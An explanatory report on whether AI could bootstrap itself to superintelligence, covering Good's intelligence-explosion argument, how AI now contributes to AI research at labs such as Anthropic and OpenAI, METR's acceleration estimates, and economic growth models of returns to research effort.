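# How a general intelligence could become superintelligent, and what knowledge it would need

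## What superintelligence and bootstrapping mean

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best people in nearly all intellectual fields. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not count, because it can do nothing else. A general intelligence only has to do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a skilled person. Bootstrapping is the idea that a general intelligence could become a superintelligence largely through its own work, since making better AI systems is an intellectual task. Take-off is the period in which that would happen, from about human level to superintelligence.

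Writers differ widely on how capable a system must be to count as superintelligent. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects sixty years of definitions in this area. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers required a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, requires a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. A forecast of when AI will meet the *AI 2027* definition therefore does not apply to Chalmers's. This report uses a meaning close to the *AI 2027* one from here on.

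### Three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, separated three ways in which a mind could outclass ours.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. At a thousand times human speed, it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, and the outside world would seem almost motionless to it.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes what amounts to an example. If AI systems matched experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems do, a single leading developer's computers could sustain a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

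A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The usual comparison is with other animals. A thousand chimpanzees would not work out long division in a thousand years, and adding more chimpanzees or more time would not help.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the task of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side finish only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others, so their ultimate reach is the same even if their immediate abilities differ. He also listed reasons why digital minds could surpass biological ones. For instance, electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons,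 and software is easy to edit and duplicate. Easy duplication matters a great deal for bootstrapping, because training a physicist takes decades and yields one physicist, whereas a developer that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow.

### Good's argument and the step it does not prove

Alan Turing said in 1951 that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", a remark that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places near the head of a timeline of such ideas. The version that stuck came from Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Turing. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most writers date to 1965, argued roughly as follows:

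1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. *(Steps 1 to 3 do not prove this.)*
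5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 3 is fairly convincing. People designed the machine, and by definition it designs better than people do, so it should be able to improve on their work. Step 4 relies on the word "unquestionably" instead of an argument. The next machine may be only slightly better, it may take a very long time to design, or the improvement after that may be much harder.

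In *The Singularity*, Chalmers restated Good's argument and supplied a premise that would help close the gap. This premise, which he called the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also saw how it could fail. If a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines' intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began.

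Even if the thesis held perfectly, it would not determine how fast intelligence improves. If every generation beats the last by 10%, a thousandfold improvement takes 73 generations. How long that takes depends on the generation time, the length of one turn of the improvement loop. Long training runs can currently last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and at one generation per three-month run, the improvement would take about eighteen years. That would be remarkable progress but hardly an explosion, which would require larger improvements per generation or shorter generation times.

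Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists (2026) make the same objection with a formal model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They conclude that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop stalls because it needs something AI cannot supply.

### What people mean by "recursive self-improvement"

The origin of this phrase is unclear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, popularised it in the 2000s while extending Good's argument. By 2026 it had spread well beyond specialists, and people were using it to mean different things. A note from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes three uses.

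- *Any feedback.* Some people, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy among them, apply the phrase whenever a model's abilities help to improve models. This is a very easy test to pass. Better chips have long run better chip-design software, so chips improve themselves in the same sense.
- *Full automation.* Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the company that makes the Claude models, keeps the phrase for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic adds that AI has not reached that point.
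- *Runaway growth.* Others, such as the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, want feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on what the phrase means. Anthropic reported that as of May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. If any feedback counts, recursive self-improvement is well under way. If the phrase means full automation, it has not begun, because people at Anthropic still choose most of the goals. If it means runaway growth, the relevant measure is the strength of the whole feedback loop, not the share of code. Cunningham and colleagues, in a rough calculation that they hedge heavily, put that strength below the level needed for progress to speed up unaided. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, has distinguished a "maximalist"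 version of recursive self-improvement from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies see only a compounding speed-up in their own productivity.

In the technical survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) adds a condition that looser uses of the term omit, that the gains must strengthen the system's capacity to produce further gains. Repeated optimisation alone doesn't meet this condition. For example, a program that tunes a model a thousand times with a tuner that never changes doesn't qualify, however good the model gets. Wen finds that existing systems do improve how they produce later updates in limited settings, but that nobody has yet shown improvement that reliably accelerates.

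It is also unclear what "self" refers to in "self-improvement", a question Salvaggio (2026) raises in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. When a model writes training code for its successor, the model itself does not get better, and the thing that improves is more like a company's whole line of models, together with the staff and computers that produce it.

From here on, "recursive self-improvement" has a broad sense and other terms carry the stronger claims:

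| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems contributing to the making of better AI systems, whether or not people are still involved |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power |
| Intelligence explosion | An AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less |
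| Finite-time singularity | A property of some growth equations, in which the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date |

A self-sustaining acceleration can be mild. If progress ran at 10% a year, then 11%, then 12%, with no extra staff or chips, it would qualify, but nobody would call it an explosion. The two papers that matter most here also differ in how they define "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues use the term in the table's sense, while Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, which the table lists as a finite-time singularity. No real machine reaches infinity, so an equation that predicts this must stop describing the world before the predicted date.

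### How developers make a current model

Today's leading AI systems are large language models. Each is a network whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and making one mostly means finding good values for them.

The developer first trains the network on a vast quantity of text, much of it from the internet. The network guesses each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word), and after every batch of guesses, the training program adjusts the weights to make the right answers a little more likely. Guessing well across physics papers, court rulings and bug reports requires much of the knowledge in those texts, so the model picks up knowledge that no programmer put there. Developers also train the network on demonstrations, in which experts show how to do a task.

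The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker marks which attempts succeeded, and the training program makes the choices behind the successes more likely. This method suits verifiable tasks, whose results a checker can test quickly and with few resources, such as writing a proof or a program with tests. Chan and colleagues say that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of feedback and on synthetic data, which is training data that AI systems produce.

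After that the developer runs the model, a stage known as inference. A model that can use tools may work in a cycle, writing code, running it, reading any errors and trying again. Developers call such a system an agent. Running a model ordinarily doesn't change its weights, so what an agent learns during a day's research has no lasting effect on the model until a person or another program uses it to train the model further or build a successor. This is why the improvement loop has a generation time.

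Each stage uses computing power, which the field calls compute. Compute can be divided into three types by use. Training compute goes into the final model. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, many of which never reach a product. Inference compute runs trained models, for customers or for the developer's own research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the other 90% into experiments. They found no data on how much inference compute companies devote to research.

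Better methods let developers reach a given capability with less training compute. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when the compute needed halves. One simple measure is the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving it about every nine months.

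Two measures of capability come up often. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours on software tasks, meaning tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours. The model may finish them much sooner. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks, or standard tests. Cunningham and colleagues consider both measures useful but flawed.

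### Two separate questions

Whether a general intelligence could bootstrap its way to superintelligence turns on two questions that Good's argument runs together.

Whether AI progress accelerates depends partly on how strong the loop of improvement is. Cunningham and colleagues consider a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency, with the number of human researchers and the amount of compute held fixed. The better AI that results helps with the research. Progress accelerates if new improvements then arrive more than 1% faster, and growth gradually fades if they arrive less than 1% faster.

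The other is whether the system can get the knowledge it needs. In an earlier version of his argument, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton or better. People would then "educate it and teach it its own construction", and only afterwards ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. The famous 1965 passage starts with a machine that already surpasses everyone at everything, and doesn't discuss how it learned what it knows.

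Fields differ greatly in how a machine could learn them. In AI research, as Chan and colleagues point out, an agent can change some code, run it and soon see whether the change helped. In biology, it might have to wait for feedback from the physical world that is slower, noisier and more expensive. So a strong self-improvement loop does not guarantee broad knowledge. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising its own algorithms without a matching gain in other useful work. Such a system might train neural networks better than any person and still be unable to tell whether a new drug damages the human liver. It is also possible for a system to absorb everything people have written down, yet for each improvement to itself to be harder to make than the last.

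## How AI systems do AI research now

Each cycle of the improvement loop is mostly ordinary research. Someone chooses a question, designs an experiment, writes the code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. From time to time, the methods that worked go into training a new model. AI systems now help with all of these steps, but they are much better at some than at others. Most of the evidence comes from the companies doing the work, which have access to details that outsiders lack but also have an interest in how the work looks.

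### Choosing a question and designing the experiment

People still choose the research questions. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. The company thinks these gaps matter less than they seem to, because big new ideas such as the transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, arrive years apart. In between, most progress comes from scaling something up, finding out what breaks and fixing it. That's a reasonable point, but incremental work needs judgement too, and Anthropic says people are still better at knowing which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end.

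Once a person has set the problem and a way to score the answers, agents can do the rest of the design. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points, scoring 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and recovered 97%.

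This comparison somewhat overstates the agents' ability. They worked for 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of compute, whereas two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. And the problem had a numerical score, which made it a verifiable task, the kind that suits agents best. Still, the agents designed every experiment, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

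Some evidence suggests that models can also judge research ideas before anyone tests them. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted which ideas would succeed, in some situations more accurately than human experts.

### Writing and running the code

AI has taken over more of the coding than of any other step. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the lines of code it merged into production to Claude. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was a low single-digit percentage. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include machine-generated files that no person typed.

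The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure its share of the work, because engineers still have to decide what to build and check the result. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI lets people produce a lot of very low-value code with little effort.

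One of Anthropic's own examples shows how hard this is to measure. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic presents this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The fixes were useful, but they can't have been worth four years of an engineer's salary to the company, or it would have paid someone to make them.

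Human review has become a new bottleneck at Anthropic because there is more code to review. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes first. Anthropic ran it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Anthropic tests how well each new model runs experiments by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52 times, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and it doesn't show how much a model could speed up real training. The rise from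 3 to 52 on the same task is much better evidence that models are improving at this kind of work, although the task is about as well suited to AI as research tasks get, with a fixed goal and a measured result after every attempt.

Bugs in real research code can be harder to find. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers, and in about two hours it traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting, which would normally take two to three days. Anthropic chose this example, but it also reports a success rate across all of its most open-ended coding tasks. Claude succeeded on 76% of them in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude model judges success and the rate can also shift when staff hand over different kinds of work. According to Chan and colleagues,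 GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

### Reading the result and deciding what comes next

After each result, a researcher has to choose the next step, and a poor choice can waste days. Anthropic tested how well models make this choice, using records of sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked each model to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposal from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

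Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person's next move was wrong, so the 64% doesn't measure how often the models beat people in general. To check the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

Suppose a model took over all such decisions, winning 64% of the time when the researcher would have taken a wrong turn and 20% of the time when the researcher would have chosen well. If *p* is the share of decisions at which researchers take a wrong turn, the model wins 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of the time. It would therefore beat the researcher more often than not only if researchers took a wrong turn at more than about 68% of their decisions, which seems unlikely at Anthropic. A model with these win rates is more useful for second opinions, provided that the researcher can tell when its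 suggestion is better.

### Training the successor

AI systems also work on the models that will replace them. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying it uses agents that execute code "in training, evaluating, and securing future models". But people still seem to make the most important contributions to model training. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said an outside review of his company concluded that AI can't yet make them on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

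### How much of the whole job AI does

In September 2026 Anthropic tried to put one number on all this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index based on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the upper levels:

| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development, August 2026 |
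|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large portions of a task, under close human direction | Roughly two-thirds |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, decides what to do, then develops, tests and deploys the solution | None |

The company reported only that AL3 and AL4 together exceed 90%, so the two-thirds figure comes from subtracting the 26% from that total. The share at AL4 was below 1% in February.

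That is a very fast rise, but the measurement behind it is rough. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate them. Directing an AI closely is hard to distinguish from supervising it, so a small change in how a rater reads a Slack thread could move a lot of work from one level to the next. AI could also lead a quarter of the work but a smaller share of the important work, since a routine clean-up and a decision about the next training run can both count as tasks.

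In the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra to be that intern. The definition is less demanding than the name might suggest, because people supply both the task and the direction. Help Net Security reported that a person had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Because that figure excludes failed tasks, agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, which is hard to reconcile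 with the steep rise in Anthropic's index.

### Tests by outsiders

Researchers have also had AI systems attempt the whole research process. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu et al., *Nature*, March 2026) describes a pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. One of the pipeline's papers passed peer review at a workshop attached to a leading machine-learning conference. This was a first, but Chan and colleagues point out that workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than the main conference.

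Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked the original researchers to assess the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers rejected both results. Another run of one project, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

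Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the judges may have been harder to please because they had already answered the questions in their own way. But they also knew the questions better than any workshop reviewer could, and their verdicts fit Anthropic's internal finding that Claude carries out experiments well but has weaker judgement about what makes them worth running.

Newer models haven't closed the gap in at least one workplace. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of its research findings, reports a November 2026 test of six models on real tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard that the group expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest scores on the group's own Capabilities Index. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building models, so the test is only indirect evidence about the improvement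 loop.

### How much faster the research goes

Researchers report very large productivity gains from AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model put the gain at about 12 times on average in informal Slack polls. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

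There are good reasons to discount these answers. Anthropic expected the true gain in March to be somewhat below 4, and noted METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In May, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report for its small sample and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR was more critical of the October polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called them very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much.

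Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much gains in staff productivity speed up Anthropic's overall progress. In the spring Anthropic estimated that doubling its rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* took this to mean that staff would have to work about 40 times faster, and rejected that estimate. Redwood guessed that progress would double if everyone worked about five times faster. On that view, Anthropic's staff could not have become four times as productive in March, because its models would then have been improving at nearly twice the speed.

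By November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had provided an outside estimate of the pace. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had climbed 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of earlier progress in one.

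METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Its guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, or around 0.8 of that extra year. If so, Anthropic's spring estimate probably required far too large a speedup, since the pace has nearly doubled without anyone claiming that staff work 40 times faster. Redwood's rule of thumb fits better, and would put the real gain at a little under five times, well below the 12 times that people reported. Some of that difference could arise because the 12 describes the newest model, while the 1.9 is an average over a year.

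The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The index also relies on tasks with easily checked answers, so it could overstate the improvement in messier work. METR judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

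Outsiders can't check much of this. The newest data points are models that Anthropic hadn't released, which finished training between July and October. The case is weaker without them, and Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that other developers could learn from them how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

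Some observers thought the acceleration should not have surprised anyone. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with Claude Opus 5.5 about six weeks earlier. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

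If the pace of progress has really doubled, AI's help with research has probably had some effect on it, but the doubling does not show that the loop could keep accelerating without more people or chips.

### How many researchers the chips could run

All these figures describe AI working alongside a few thousand people. If models became as good as expert researchers, the number of workers could change far more than the speed of each one. Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer could run at least millions of such models, using a short calculation that follows an earlier one by Denain and colleagues.

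The calculation measures text in tokens, or word fragments. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10^5 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which the calculation treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing gives

10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction in the tokens per working day, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

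This holds only for expert-level models at today's running costs. Current models aren't yet at that level, as the rejected NeurIPS projects suggest, so the 20 million are a possible future workforce. They may also cost more than the calculation implies, because the token count comes from a 2024 benchmark and an agent that thinks for longer uses more tokens per day.

Anthropic's safety project allows a rough check in dollars. Its agents used $18,000 of compute over 800 hours, or about $180 for an eight-hour day. Twenty million such workers would cost $3.6 billion a day. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 bill for computing and infrastructure at just under $10 billion, which works out at about $110 million a day. At $180 each, that would pay for about 600,000 workers, less than a third of the low end of the range. This estimate could easily be too low, because the $18,000 may reflect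 retail prices or include the cost of running experiments as well as the agents. But there is a case for counting the cost of experiments, because a researcher who can't run them isn't much use.

The 20 million also assumes that the developer uses all its inference compute for research and serves no customers. If it used a tenth for research, the central estimate would fall to 2 million. Actual use is much lower. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Running around the clock, they would fill 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day, about a two-hundredth of the 20 million, and few of them would match an expert researcher. However, Epoch AI estimates from chip sales that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

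The hardest assumption to defend is that 20 million artificial researchers would do 20 million times the work of one. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that extra researchers may duplicate one another's efforts, and that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace a single genius. The artificial researchers would also have to share the computers on which they test their ideas. If a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million artificial ones and bought no more computing power for experiments, each would have one ten-thousandth as much as a human researcher had.

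## Whether each improvement pays for the next

Research fields tend to need more and more people to keep up the same pace, and doubling the staff rarely doubles the progress. A workforce of AIs would face the same problems, but its discoveries could also make it larger. If the AIs found a way to run themselves on half the computing power, the same chips could run twice as many of them. Progress would then speed up only if the extra research outweighed the extra difficulty of the next discovery.

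### The growth equation

Economists often describe this trade-off with an equation from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for which algorithmic efficiency is one measure.
- dA/dt is the speed at which A rises.
- E is research effort, roughly the number of researchers at work, whether they are people or AI systems.
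- λ (lambda) sets how much faster discoveries come when effort increases. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast.
- β (beta) sets how much harder discoveries get as the software improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, which makes the role of β easier to see:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed team, E stays the same, so the growth rate falls as A rises. If β is 1, the rate halves every time A doubles, so a team that took one year to double the software's efficiency would need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after.

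Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find, a phrase from the title of a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chan and colleagues cite that paper as evidence that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress. AI research has also used up some easy discoveries that helped a lot but can't be made again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

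For the growth rate to stay steady, E^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of effort is then enough for λ/β doublings of software quality. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, it makes the software only about 1.4 times as good. (Strictly, r refers to cumulative effort, but when effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort grows at the same rate.)

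### When AI does all the research

In most industries, better products don't produce more researchers. Under full automation they would, and Chan and colleagues represent this by setting E = kA, where k is a constant. Software that is twice as good then supplies twice as much research effort. Substituting this into the growth equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (kA)^λ = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives

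growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

A doubling of software quality makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard, but it also doubles the workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ. If λ is greater than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises with every improvement. If they are equal, the growth rate stays constant, and if λ is smaller, the growth rate gradually falls.

The assumption that E = kA is most plausible when software improves by needing less compute to run, because the same chips can then run proportionally more copies. It is less plausible when the models become smarter, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter model is equivalent to. Chan and colleagues assume that this number rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they admit is questionable.

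Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an early detailed case for this kind of acceleration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). They concluded that even if hardware stopped improving once AI could do all AI research, software progress alone could plausibly keep getting faster. One objection is that even a huge workforce has to wait for experiments and training runs to finish. They replied that better algorithms have historically made both more efficient, so these waits could shrink as the software improved.

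Chan and colleagues estimate that under full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. But if r is below 1, even this growth would not offset the rising difficulty of research.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed fully automated AI research, so estimates of r compare how fast software improved in the past with how fast human research effort grew. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), made this comparison for three areas of AI. They measured software quality by training efficiency, and research effort by the number of different authors who had published in each area.

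For comparison, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates progress after full automation, with compute held constant and AI labour proportional to software quality. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated r for computer chess. Tadepalli collects most of the figures below.

| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
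|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas | None | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

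Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values both above and below it. Language models, the most relevant area, have the highest central estimate, and the lower end of their 90% interval is just above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they call for experiments to improve the evidence.

An r below 1 would still allow a lot of progress. If r were 0.73, the bottom of the computer-vision interval, with β at 1 and a first doubling that took 4.5 months, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last. A thousandfold improvement would then take about ten years, compared with less than four at a constant pace.

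### How quickly the gains would compound

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three areas, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They then calculate how long AI progress would take to become ten times as fast:

1. The growth rate depends on A^(λ−β), and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
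2. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.
3. A tenfold growth rate requires log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 doublings, or about 8.5.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double training efficiency.
5. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months.

After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else, such as a shortage of compute, slows progress.

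But the λ of 1.40 in this calculation is strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually interpret λ as a measure of duplicated effort. Two teams may run the same experiment, so doubling the number of researchers should less than double the rate of discovery. For this reason, λ cannot exceed 1 in Tadepalli's model. Researchers do sometimes help one another, but Chan and colleagues themselves warn of duplicated work.

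Taken literally, this value gives absurd results. If a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million artificial ones of the same ability, research effort would rise 10,000-fold and, according to the equation, progress would be about 400,000 times as fast. The value is probably high because compute grew alongside the number of researchers, and the estimate includes gains from better chips in the researchers' contribution.

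The choice of λ matters even if r is right. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly. Suppose λ is 0.7, which allows for a fair amount of duplication, and β is 0.5. Then r is 1.4, almost exactly as before, but λ − β is only 0.2. Chan and colleagues don't consider this case, but applying their method to it gives a tenfold pace after about 31 months:

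| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 76% | 87% |
| Doublings needed for a tenfold pace | 8.5 | 16.6 |
| Total improvement in software by then | About 370-fold | About 100,000-fold |
| Time needed | About 17 months | About 31 months |

The extra fourteen months matter less than the extra improvement in software. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits, although nobody knows where those limits are. A process that needs a 100,000-fold improvement in software to become ten times as fast is much more likely to reach those limits first.

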